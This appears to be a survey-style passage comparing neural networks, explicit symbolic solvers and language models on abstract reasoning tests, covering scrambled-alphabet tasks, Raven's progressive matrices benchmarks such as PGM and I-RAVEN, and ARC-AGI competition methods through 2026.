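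Long and colleagues gave the scrambled-alphabet test to five models from 2026, using 600 problems on neighbouring letters and 600 on letters two places apart. The six tasks include finding the next letter, sorting a string and repairing a sequence with one wrong letter.

| Model | Neighbouring letters, % correct | Two places apart, % correct | Weakest task, two places apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.17 | 97.33 | extending a sequence, 93% |
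| Kimi-K3 | 90.50 | 85.33 | repairing, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67 | 76.00 | sorting, 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33 | 62.67 | repairing, 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67 | 29.50 | repairing, 7% |

On letters two places apart, four of the five models beat the 51.5% that people scored in an earlier study. Tests with altered alphabets no longer distinguish people from the best language models. GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% on neighbouring letters at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 99.17% at its highest, perhaps because longer reasoning lets it write out the order of the letters in its own notation.

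The weaker models' results are uneven across tasks, which would be unexpected if the models represented the alphabet explicitly. A program that stored the order of the letters could use it for all six tasks, but Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 3% of the broken sequences while getting about three quarters of the other problems right. People may also find some of the tasks much harder than others, but Long and colleagues collected no human data to check this, and they used only one scrambled alphabet.

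### Variables or an approximation

Yang and colleagues think their results partly support both sides of the old dispute. The models needed no built-in symbols, as defenders of neural networks had said, but they seem to have succeeded by developing symbols of their own. The researchers leave open whether the heads implement symbol processing exactly or only approximate it.

Some of the evidence for real variables is strong. A simple decoder trained on the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads identified the rule 98.6% of the time in prompts that had no words in common with its training prompts. Wessel tested this causally in Llama 3.1-8B by replacing the outputs of the symbolic induction heads with those from prompts that followed the same rule but shared no words with the target. With one example in the target prompt, this raised accuracy on ABA from 60% to 83%, the same gain as when the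 words matched.

In smaller models, however, the words still mattered. Patching from prompts with different words had 69% of the full effect in Gemma 2-2B and 52% in Qwen 3-4B. Yang and colleagues found traces of the particular words alongside the roles in the heads' outputs.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) raise a more serious problem in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They studied function vectors, the summed outputs of a few heads, which can make a model carry out a task when added to its internal state. Yang and colleagues had found that these heads are largely the same as the symbolic induction heads (a correlation of 0.86). If these heads handle abstract roles, the vector for "opposite" should not depend on the prompt's wording.

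In Opiełka and colleagues' experiments, the effect of a function vector depended heavily on the language and format of the examples it came from. They gave Llama-3.1 70B a prompt in which antonyms competed with French translations, ending with "salty". A function vector from English antonym examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French examples favoured French words, and one from multiple-choice questions mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. Other attention heads represented the concept similarly across formats, and their vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases. But these heads had little effect on the model's answers in ordinary use, and at most four of the top 20 were also among the top 20 heads behind function vectors.

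This weakens the claim that one general symbol system lies behind all such tasks. It does not refute the circuit for ABA, because antonyms draw on stored knowledge of words and the format changes were large. Yang and colleagues' own comparison also weakens that claim. The heads that mattered for the successor and predecessor rules overlapped substantially, but the symbolic induction heads' scores for synonyms and antonyms were negatively correlated (−0.63).

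The evidence best supports the view that the larger models have something close to variables for patterns of repetition among arbitrary words. Li and Webb's experiments suggest that varied data make a network develop them. There is no comparable evidence for relations such as "opposite". The patching experiments also tested only rules that apply once. Lake and Baroni's network failed when one familiar rule was nested inside another, and results on ABA and ABB cannot show whether a language model's heads would handle that case.

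## Raven's matrices: shortcuts, new rules and larger values

The ABA and ABB prompts use words to test one rule at a time. Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the psychologist John Raven introduced in 1936 as a test of human intelligence, often combine several rules in one picture puzzle. The puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. The test-taker chooses the missing picture from a set of candidates, typically eight, without being told the rules. Programs can generate millions of these puzzles, so researchers have used them to compare networks that learn from raw pictures with solvers that contain explicit rules.

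### One matrix, three rules

In this example, each picture contains one object with a shape, a size from 1 to 6 and a shade of grey numbered from 1 to 10.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | triangle, size 1, shade 2 | square, size 2, shade 3 | circle, size 3, shade 5 |
| Row 2 | circle, size 3, shade 1 | triangle, size 4, shade 6 | square, size 5, shade 7 |
| Row 3 | square, size 2, shade 4 | circle, size 3, shade 2 | ? |

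Every row and column contains the same three shapes in a different order, a rule known as "distribute three". Size grows by one from each picture to the next along each row. The third shade in a row is the sum of the first two. The missing picture is therefore a triangle of size 4 and shade 6. One row would not be enough to find these rules, because the sizes in row 1 also fit addition (1 + 2 = 3), and only row 2 rules that out.

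Each matrix is a small learning problem, with two complete rows as solved examples and the third row as the query. Training a network on many matrices is therefore a form of meta-learning, although researchers in this field usually call it supervised training.

### Eight ways to divide the puzzles

*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), a dataset with 1.2 million training puzzles. Its generator first samples between one and four triples, each made of a relation, a kind of object and an attribute, such as "progression, shape, colour". It then picks values that obey these relations, keeps the remaining attributes constant or varies them at random as a distraction, and draws the pictures. The relations are progression, "consistent union" (much the same as distribute three) and the logical operations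 AND, OR and XOR. Under XOR, the third picture contains whatever appears in exactly one of the first two.

The triples used to generate the puzzles are known, so the researchers could choose exactly which ones to include in training. They defined eight regimes, which differ in what appears in the test puzzles but not in the training puzzles.

Their best network, the Wild Relation Network (WReN), turns each picture into a vector, places one candidate in the empty cell and compares every pair of the nine pictures. It adds up the results to score the candidate, repeats this for all eight candidates and picks the one with the highest score. In the neutral regime, where test puzzles come from the same source as training puzzles, WReN got 62.6% right and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, got 42.0%. Guessing gives 12.5%. The table shows WReN's accuracy in per cent on new puzzles of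 the kind it had trained on and on the test puzzles.

| Regime | What is new in the test | Training kind | Test | Test, after also learning to name the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | nothing but the puzzles | 63.0 | 62.6 | 76.9 |
| Interpolation | sizes and colours between the trained ones | 79.0 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | two attributes that never had rules together | 46.7 | 27.2 | 51.7 |
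| Held-out pairs of triples | two triples that never occurred together | 63.9 | 41.9 | 56.3 |
| Held-out triples | a triple absent from training | 63.4 | 19.0 | 20.1 |
| Held-out line type | any rule on the type of line | 59.5 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Held-out shape colour | any rule on the colour of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Extrapolation | sizes and colours above the trained range | 69.3 | 17.2 | 15.5 |

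Test sets differ in difficulty, so the drop within a row is more informative than comparing rows. The drop is moderate when the test recombines familiar triples and severe when it requires a new triple or a larger value.

For the last column, Barrett and colleagues trained the network to choose an answer and also to output the relations, objects and attributes involved, as a string of twelve binary digits. This greatly improved test scores on new combinations of familiar triples, but changed them by no more than two points in the last four regimes. Critics found a similar limit in Lake and Baroni's network, which could put new items into practised patterns but could not go far beyond them.

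Barrett and colleagues think a person who can apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes. They suggest that a network may fail at extrapolation because it cannot read colours that were missing from its training data, in this case the upper half of the scale, even if it has learned how progressions work. Accuracy on the whole puzzle doesn't show whether perception or reasoning failed, which is one reason to build solvers that keep the two apart.

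Later networks did much better in the neutral regime without solving the harder ones. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022), a survey, lists one that scored 98.0% on neutral puzzles and 14.9% on extrapolation. Only nine of the 32 methods it compares had results for all eight regimes, and the best of those averaged 47.3%. These scores date from 2018 to 2022, so they are out of date, but they show that high accuracy on neutral puzzles, the headline figure at the time, did not mean a network could handle the harder regimes.

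### Answers that gave themselves away

Another set, RAVEN (2019), became the more popular benchmark, partly because it came with human results. It has 70,000 puzzles in seven layouts, from a single object in the centre to a grid of up to nine. The puzzles average 6.3 rules each, compared with 1.4 in PGM. People scored 84.4%. A network called CoPINet soon reached 91.4%, apparently better than people.

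The success had little to do with the rules. RAVEN's generator made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the correct one. The left column below shows the answer set this produces for the puzzle above, and the right column shows a balanced set of the kind used in the repaired benchmark, I-RAVEN.

| RAVEN-style candidates | I-RAVEN-style candidates |
|---|---|
| **triangle, size 4, shade 6** | **triangle, size 4, shade 6** |
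| triangle, size 4, shade 2 | triangle, size 4, shade 9 |
| triangle, size 4, shade 9 | triangle, size 1, shade 6 |
| triangle, size 1, shade 6 | triangle, size 1, shade 9 |
| triangle, size 5, shade 6 | square, size 4, shade 6 |
| square, size 4, shade 6 | square, size 4, shade 9 |
| circle, size 4, shade 6 | square, size 1, shade 6 |
| pentagon, size 4, shade 6 | square, size 1, shade 9 |

Of the eight candidates on the left, five are triangles, six have size 4 and six have shade 6. Picking the most common value of each attribute gives the right answer without looking at the matrix. I-RAVEN generates its candidates with a branching procedure that changes an attribute in half of them at each step and keeps it in the other half. Every value on the right therefore appears exactly four times, and the answer can't be identified from the candidates alone.

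A version of CoPINet that received only the candidate answers scored 94.2% on RAVEN, more than the version that received the whole puzzle. On I-RAVEN, a corrected version of the dataset, the candidates-only network scored 14.2%, about the level of guessing, and the full CoPINet scored 46.1%. The candidates in RAVEN-FAIR, another corrected version, still give some information about the answer, since a network without access to the matrix scored 17.2%. The same is true of PGM, where a network that received only the candidates scored 22.4%.

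### A solver with the rules written in

Explicit solvers are older than these benchmarks. CogSketch, which looks for matching structure between descriptions of pictures, was tested on Raven's original Standard Progressive Matrices. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, the four puzzles it failed were among the six that people find hardest. Earlier logical solvers had no good way to handle uncertainty about what a picture contains. To address this, *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) introduced PrAE, which combines a list of rules with a neural network that outputs probabilities.

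1. A small network scans each picture region by region. It estimates how likely a region is to contain an object, and how likely each shape, size and shade is.
2. A fixed procedure combines these estimates into probabilities for the whole picture, including the number and positions of its objects.
3. For each attribute, the solver computes how well every rule on its list explains the eight given pictures. This is the "abduction" in its name.
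4. It applies the best rule to the third row, which yields probabilities for the missing picture.
5. It compares this prediction with each candidate and picks the closest.

The third step uses the formula

$$P(r \mid \text{pictures}) \;\propto \sum_{S \,\in\, \text{valid}(r)} \;\prod_{i=1}^{8} P(s_i = S_i)$$

where $S$ is a way of assigning values to the eight pictures that obeys rule $r$, and $P(s_i = S_i)$ is the network's probability that picture $i$ has the value $S_i$.

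Suppose the network reads every shade in the example matrix with certainty except the third in row 1, where it gives shade 5 a probability of 0.8 and shade 4 a probability of 0.2. Addition requires row 1 to be 2, 3, 5, which has a probability of 0.8. Row 2 is 1, 6, 7, which fits with certainty, so addition scores 0.8. A progression by one requires row 1 to be 2, 3, 4, which has a probability of 0.2, but row 2 breaks the rule, so the score is zero. Addition therefore scores higher despite the uncertain shade. If the network also gives a probability of only 0.9 that row 3 starts with shade 4, and 0.1 that it starts with shade 5, it predicts shade 6 for the missing picture with a probability of 0.9 and shade 7 with 0.1.

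PrAE cannot exploit RAVEN's shortcut because it makes its prediction before comparing it with the candidates. It is trained on the right answer and the right rule for each attribute, without labels for the individual shapes, sizes or shades.

Zhang and colleagues trained PrAE and competing models on only one layout, a two-by-two grid of objects, and tested them on all seven. PrAE averaged 65.0% on RAVEN and 77.0% on I-RAVEN. CoPINet, the end-to-end network that did best on RAVEN, averaged 53.0% there and 22.8% on I-RAVEN. PrAE also beat the human average on layouts with two objects side by side or one above the other. The same rules apply in every layout, and they were built into PrAE before training.

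Small uncertainties about individual objects add up as a grid holds more of them. The network classified the sizes of individual objects with about 71% accuracy in both the two-by-two and three-by-three grids, but the solver identified the rule for size in 90% of the two-by-two puzzles and only 65% of the three-by-three ones. Its final accuracy on three-by-three grids was 28.6% on RAVEN and 45.6% on I-RAVEN.

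### Searching all rules at once

PrAE's exhaustive scoring also takes a lot of computation. A three-by-three grid with at least one object has 511 possible patterns of occupied positions. The distribute-three rule allows more than 260 million ways to choose and arrange three of these patterns, so Zhang and colleagues had to restrict the search. In *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by representing values as long vectors whose combinations mirror the rules.

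To test the distribute-three rule, the solver multiplies the vectors of the three pictures in a row, using a form of multiplication in which order does not matter. Two rows with the same three patterns therefore have the same product, so one comparison replaces a search through the possible arrangements. When the network is unsure of a value, the solver adds the vectors of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, and the same multiplication covers all the cases.

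Given the true attributes of 2,000 three-by-three puzzles, the unrestricted version of PrAE's rule module took 10.7 days and got 97.5% right, while the vector version took 63 minutes and got 96.9% right. The table compares complete systems working from pictures and also lists end-to-end networks. Its figures date from 2019 to 2022.

| System | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| CoPINet, end-to-end | 91.4 | 46.1 |
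| SCL, end-to-end, as first published | 91.6 | 95.0 |
| SCL, retrained by Hersche and colleagues for each layout | 87.2 | 83.9 |
| PrAE, retrained by Hersche and colleagues | 60.3 | 71.1 |
| Vector solver with explicit rules | 87.7 | 88.1 |
| People | 84.4 | |

Whether the explicit solver outperformed SCL depends on which SCL score is used. SCL (Scattering Compositional Learner) is a small network with about 137,000 weights that applies the same component to separate parts of its internal representation. It came second in Hersche and colleagues' comparison with their vector solver, but its published score on I-RAVEN is higher than the solver's, and a later training method raised that score to 96.8%. The conditions differed, since Hersche and colleagues trained their solver only on RAVEN and built a separate one for each layout. Still, on familiar kinds of picture, a network without explicit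 rules could do at least as well.

The explicit vector solver's advantage was clearer on new combinations of attribute and rule. When training omitted one pairing, such as constant shape, the solver beat two end-to-end networks by a wide margin on puzzles that needed it. Its perception generalised less well than its reasoning. With the encoding it normally used, the picture-reading network could not recognise objects that combined familiar attribute values in a new way. A different encoding raised accuracy on these objects to at most 72%.

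The comparison also favors both explicit solvers, because the rules on their lists are the ones that generated the puzzles. Zhang and colleagues consider this a limitation of their method and say that an ideal solver would work out the rules by itself.

### Training on relations between puzzles

The alternative is to leave the rules out and train a network in a way that pushes it towards them. One method, which Małkiński and Mańdziuk helped develop, trains a network to give similar internal representations to puzzles that share the same rules and different ones to unrelated puzzles. The network then learns to choose answers. The table shows SCL's test accuracy, in per cent, in the eight PGM regimes with this method, with ordinary training, and with the method of naming the rules that Barrett and colleagues had tried.

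| Regime | Ordinary training | Naming the rules | Comparing puzzles first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 85.6 | 87.1 | 71.1 |
| Interpolation | 55.8 | 56.0 | 70.9 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 40.8 | 79.6 | 66.0 |
| Held-out pairs of triples | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.7 |
| Held-out triples | 27.0 | 23.0 | 22.1 |
| Held-out line type | 15.1 | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| Held-out shape colour | 12.7 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
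| Extrapolation | 17.3 | 19.8 | 21.9 |

Both methods have nearly the same effect that naming the rules had on WReN. They help with recombination, in one case almost doubling the score, but scores in the four hardest regimes stay close to chance. Comparing puzzles first also lowered the score on neutral puzzles by more than 14 points.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Few-shot Visual Reasoning with Meta-analogical Contrastive Learning*, tried a method closer to the meta-learning described earlier. They replaced one picture in a matrix with noise and trained the network to represent the relations in the damaged matrix the same way as those in the original, since the rules had not changed. They then extended this to pairs of puzzles that share a rule but differ in their shapes.

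The method helped most when data were scarce. With 651 training puzzles, the best variant got 62.0% right on RAVEN, compared with 40.3% for plain CoPINet. When networks trained on triangles, squares and hexagons were tested on puzzles with pentagons and circles, CoPINet scored 48.75% and the best variant 73.75%. Training on pairs of puzzles gave most variants a small gain but lowered the best one to 63.75%. A network trained on single objects and tested on the other six layouts reached only 25% to 49%.

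The larger gains may be overstated. All the scores in the test with new shapes are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test set of about 80 puzzles. With so few puzzles, chance differences of several points are likely. Changing only the number of puzzles per training step moved CoPINet's score from 25% to 48.75%. The experiments also used the original RAVEN, in which a network can find the answer from the candidates alone, whatever shapes they contain.

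### Matrices as numbers

Researchers can test a language model's reasoning separately from perception by giving it the attributes as text. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes how Webb and co-workers did this by turning Raven-style problems into matrices of digits that kept the same relations.

Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Learning to Reason*, gave the single-object puzzles from I-RAVEN to GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B as rows of numbers. They chose the single-object layout because it is harder for language models than it looks, whereas in the grid layouts a model can score well from the last row alone. With careful prompting, GPT-4 reached 93.2% and Llama 85.0%. Most of the errors involved arithmetic. One puzzle that GPT-4 got wrong had the rows 8, 2, 6 and 1, 0, 1, followed by 8, 7 and a gap. The rule is subtraction and the answer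 is 1.

I-RAVEN-X tests how far this weakness goes by keeping the same rules but using rows of ten numbers and values up to 1,000. One row began with 611, and the other numbers were all zeros except 2 and 551. The answer is 611 − 2 − 551 = 58, but GPT-4 wrote 352. On the arithmetic rule, the language models' accuracy fell below 10% as the range of values grew.

The explicit solver in the comparison, ARLC, remained accurate. It represents a number as a vector divided into four blocks, each with a single 1 among 256 positions. If the code for the number 1 has its 1 at position 5 in one block, the code for 3 has it at position 15 and the code for 4 at position 20. Combining the codes for 3 and 4 adds their positions, which gives 35, the position for 7. Addition is therefore one fixed operation, and subtraction is its inverse. Positions wrap around at the end of a block, so codes of this size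 start to repeat after at most 256 values. A wider range needs an adjusted code, but the solver does not have to learn its rules again.

ARLC also partly avoids the need for handwritten rules. It starts with a general template, a chain of additions and subtractions with empty slots, and training determines which pictures fill the slots. The distribute-three rule fits this template too, because adding up a complete row and subtracting the two known values of the last row leaves the missing one. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations* that ARLC outperformed earlier neural and neuro-symbolic solvers on I-RAVEN, including on pairings of attribute and rule absent from training. When they programmed the rules in by hand and then continued training, accuracy improved and the solver did not forget the rules.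 ARLC can still learn only rules that such a chain can express.

The scores for GPT-4 and Llama are out of date. The prompts also told the models to return only the missing numbers, so they could not write out the sums, and people would do badly at ten-term arithmetic under that restriction. The test also favoured ARLC, which has addition built into its code. Still, the comparison shows that models which could answer most small puzzles had not acquired a rule for addition that worked for any number.

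### Reasoning models on text and pictures

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 200 text matrices made of character strings and 140 picture puzzles from RAVEN. The models did better on the text, but people did better on the pictures. Nine volunteers got 43.0% of the text puzzles right when choosing among eight answers, compared with a human average of about 81% on the pictures.

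On text, the best models matched or exceeded these volunteers, though none of the reported scores is close to perfect. GPT-5 scored 54.0% with multiple choice and 60.5% when it had to write the answer itself, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56.0% to 38.5%. Switching off step-by-step reasoning raised multiple-choice scores on text, perhaps because long deliberation gave the models more opportunity to reason their way to a wrong candidate. In their written reasoning, the models reported features that were not in the picture and overlooked simple rules such as XOR in favour of more elaborate ones, such as a symmetry across the whole grid.

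The text and picture sets contain different puzzles, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. However, the picture puzzles came from the original RAVEN, which should have made them easier, because the image showed all eight candidate answers and the correct one could be identified by its having the most common attributes. Models that still did worse on pictures probably had trouble reading them. Most of these models date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

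Explicit rules help least when a solver has to read new pictures. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) tests this with a solver that learns its rules from puzzles with simple shapes, such as rectangles and triangles. The solver then has to apply those rules, without further training, to puzzles with card suits and stars. The rules can run along rows, columns or diagonals.

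Haznitrama and colleagues did not test an explicit solver, so their results do not show which approach is ahead in 2026. In earlier comparisons, solvers with explicit rules did better on numbers supplied as text, especially long sums, and on picture layouts absent from training. By 2022, the best end-to-end networks had caught up on familiar pictures.

Explicit solvers also need far less computation to run. ARLC has orders of magnitude fewer weights than a language model, and the vector solver's rule module takes about two seconds to process a three-by-three puzzle on an ordinary processor. Asking a language model about three attributes separately, with seven samples for each, takes 21 calls per puzzle. The main burden of the explicit approach falls on the designer, who has to list the attributes, choose the form of the rules and, for the 2022 solver, train a separate copy for every layout.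 The 2022 solver has no attribute for rotation, so it could not represent a new puzzle that depended on how its shapes were rotated. GPT-5 would only need the new puzzle in its prompt, although it might well get it wrong.

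## ARC puzzles: from hand-built search to program-writing models

The explicit solvers for Raven's matrices came with a list of the rules that generated the puzzles. No such list exists for the ARC puzzles, because people wrote them one at a time and gave each its own rule. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025, and ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, uses games instead. In 2020 the best program solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, and in late 2026 the best models solve nearly all of them.

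Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2025*. Each task has a few solved pairs of input and output grids, most often three. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver must produce the output grid for one or more test inputs, with two attempts at each. In meta-learning terms, the solved pairs are the support set and the test input is the query. The puzzles assume only what children know by about the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count a few things. Two people who tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%, and each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

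Scores come from different test sets, so some comparisons are only rough. The public evaluation tasks are online with their answers. The organisers use the "semi-private" tasks for leaderboards and have sent them to commercial models, so some may have leaked. They use the private tasks only for final competition scores.

### The same puzzle solved twice

In this small invented task, each digit is a colour and 0 is black.

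```
solved pair 1         solved pair 2         test input

0 2 0     0 0 0       4 0 0     0 0 0       0 6 0
0 0 0  →  0 0 0       0 0 5  →  4 0 0       0 1 0
3 0 0     3 2 0       8 0 0     8 0 5       7 0 0
```

Most people would see coloured cells falling to the bottom of their columns. A program for this rule takes the columns one by one, moves the black cells to the top and leaves the other cells in their old order:

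```
def transform(grid):
    columns = zip(*grid)
    fallen = [sorted(c, key=lambda v: v != 0) for c in columns]
    return [list(row) for row in zip(*fallen)]
```

It reproduces both solved pairs. On the test input it gives the rows 000, 060 and 710, with the 6 resting on the 1.

If we delete the `key` part, the shorter program still reproduces both pairs, although `sorted(c)` now arranges each column by colour number. The second pair doesn't rule this out because its 4 already stands above its 8. On the test input, the shorter program puts the 1 above the 6. A search that prefers the shortest program would therefore choose the wrong rule, one that few people would consider, since colours have no natural order. With two attempts, the solver could submit both answers.

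A network that predicts the grid directly works differently. It reads all the grids as one string of digits and writes the nine digits of the answer, without ever stating a rule. Researchers call this transduction, and they call the method that first finds a program induction. With solved pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ in the support set $S$ and a test input $x$, the two methods are

$$\text{induction: find } f \text{ with } f(x_i) = y_i \text{ for all } i, \text{ then answer } f(x)$$

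$$\text{transduction: answer } \arg\max_y \; p_\theta(y \mid S, x)$$

Induction can test its programs on the solved pairs, and any program that fails on one must be wrong. Transduction has no such check, and small errors add up. A network that gets each cell right with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others, gets a full grid of 900 cells right only 41% of the time. But transduction can answer even when nobody knows how to put the rule into code.

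### Search over hand-written operations

The first large competition was held in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the best entries mostly searched for programs in a domain-specific language (DSL). Their developers wrote grid operations such as "crop to the largest object" or "mirror" by hand. With 100 operations, there are about 100 million chains of up to four steps.

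These systems are entirely symbolic. Their developers looked at the training puzzles and decided which operations to include, but the systems themselves did not learn from the puzzles. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden tasks, and progress after that was slow. In June 2024, when the ARC Prize competitions began, the record was 33%.

### Practice on synthetic puzzles

Neural networks had raised the record to 55.5% by December 2024. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the competitions, gave its first paper award that year to *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* by Li and colleagues. They had a language model write many variations of Python programs that solve ARC training tasks. Running such a program on suitable inputs gives a new puzzle with a known solution. The puzzles serve as meta-learning episodes and the programs as a task distribution, much like the meta-grammar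 that generated Lake and Baroni's invented languages.

Li and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture on the same puzzles, one to write a program and the other to predict the output grid. The two networks solved rather different sets of puzzles. The program-writing network did better when a puzzle required exact calculation or several concepts at once, while the grid-predicting network did better on fuzzier visual concepts, where a person sees at once what belongs together but would struggle to define it in code.

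The program writer and the grid predictor are easy to combine. The system samples candidate programs until one reproduces all the solved pairs, and if none does in time, it uses the predicted grid. The program writer is neuro-symbolic, since a meta-trained network proposes rules and the Python interpreter tests them. The grid predictor uses no explicit rules when it answers, although programs generated all its training puzzles.

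The second paper award went to Akyürek and colleagues for *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*. Their network adapts its weights to each test puzzle by hiding one of the solved pairs from itself and practising on that:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i, S \setminus i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $S \setminus i$ is the support set without pair $i$. This is like MAML's inner loop without the outer loop, because the starting weights come from ordinary training on many puzzles.

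Two or three practice problems are too few, so the usual approach is to make altered copies of the whole task. Rotating and mirroring the grids gives eight versions, and the colours other than black can be swapped around. The falling-cells task has two solved pairs with five colours between them. Hiding either pair, in eight orientations and with every relabelling of the five colours, gives 241,920 different practice problems. In half of the relabellings, the colour in the top left corner of the second pair gets a higher number than the one below it, so a network that sorted colours by number would fail on them. The altered copies thus add an inductive bias that the two original pairs lack, which is that colour numbers have no meaning. A programmer could use the same test to reject `sorted(c)`.

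### Loops of guessing and correcting

In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason in steps, scored more than 75% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Everyone's scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2, whose designers removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve. Most of its tasks combine two or more hidden rules.

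The winner of the 2025 competition, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private tasks for about $0.20 per task. It extended the 2024 winning method, which relied on test-time training, and added large amounts of synthetic data. The second- and third-place entries, which scored 16.53% and 12.64%, were also neural networks that adjusted or refined their answers for each puzzle.

Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes two developers' attempt to write programs under the same conditions. After about three months of work, they scored only 1.67% on the semi-private tasks, equivalent to two puzzles out of 120. They had tried to extend SOAR, a system by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer that had done well on ARC-AGI-1. In SOAR, a language model writes and revises candidate programs, then trains on its own attempts. Even failed programs are useful for training, because a program that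 gives the wrong outputs for one puzzle is a correct solution to a different puzzle with those outputs. DreamCoder's dreams use a similar idea.

Outside the competition's limits, developers could use stronger commercial models in the same kind of loop. The table gives scores, in per cent, from *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) and from Chollet and colleagues. The test sets and computing budgets differ.

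| System (2025) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Learned from many puzzles | Explicit part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | | 24.03 | predicting grids, then test-time training | programs that generate training puzzles |
| SOAR | up to 52 | | writing and repairing programs | Python programs, run on the solved pairs |
| Pang | 77.1 | 26.0 | whatever the commercial model already knew | Python programs and a growing library of functions |
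| Berman | 79.6 | 29.4 | whatever the commercial model already knew | a loop that scores and revises rules written in English |

Berman's system is a borderline case because its later version replaced evolved Python programs with instructions in English. English can express rules that are awkward to code, but only a language model can carry them out, so they lose the exactness that makes programs attractive. Pang's system uses a library inspired by DreamCoder and scored slightly lower than Berman's, which has no library. The two systems differ in other ways, so this doesn't clearly show whether libraries help, but it is consistent with the retests in which language models gained little from stored functions.

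Chollet and colleagues call all of these refinement loops. Each one makes a guess, gets feedback from the solved pairs and improves the guess. Pang's system revises a program, and NVARC's revises the weights of a network. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

### Agents that write and test programs

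A year later, the program-writing approach worked within the competition's limits. ARC Prize had set a target of 85% on the private tasks, and its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) announced that the year would be the last for this task set. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed the target. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, almost four times NVARC's winning score.

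An entry has at most twelve hours to attempt 240 hidden tasks, running without internet access on four graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, can write about 21 million tokens, or pieces of text, in that time. The hidden tasks have about 340 test inputs, which leaves 62,000 tokens for each. That is enough for one long attempt at every input, but not for a second of the same length.

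*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives the clearest account of how to score highly under these limits. The system it describes has three stages.

1. Several copies of an agent, a language model that can use a computer, work on the same puzzle in separate workspaces, so that one copy's mistake does not mislead the others.
2. Each copy writes programs that transform the input grid, runs them and tests them.
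3. Another agent, the refiner, inspects the solutions and revises the proposed output grids.

Frieder's best entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. Its last stage matters when comparing programs with direct prediction, because the refiner can either accept the grid a program produced or correct it, so the system doesn't have to express every rule exactly in code.

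Much of the work went into fitting the model onto the hardware. The language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 176 billion weights, which would need 352 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight, while the four cards have 96 GB between them. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised sub-networks, stored others at three bits per weight, and then trained the compressed model to imitate the original. One of the selected entries also used weights improved by reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that the score came from many complementary choices.

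The symbolic part of the system consists of the programs and the interpreter that runs them. A person no longer supplies the DSL, because Python is general enough and the model decides what to write. The model's training now provides what developers in 2020 provided by choosing the operations. The failure of similar program-writing in 2025 shows how much depends on that training. A checker that rejects wrong programs doesn't help if the model never proposes the right one.

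Commercial models, which run without the competition's limits, score higher still. ARC Prize's *Results* list OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. A year earlier, the best verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Ten models share the top ARC-AGI-1 score of 98.5%, so they probably all miss the same few odd puzzles.

Weaker models still show a wide gap between the two sets.

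| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 |
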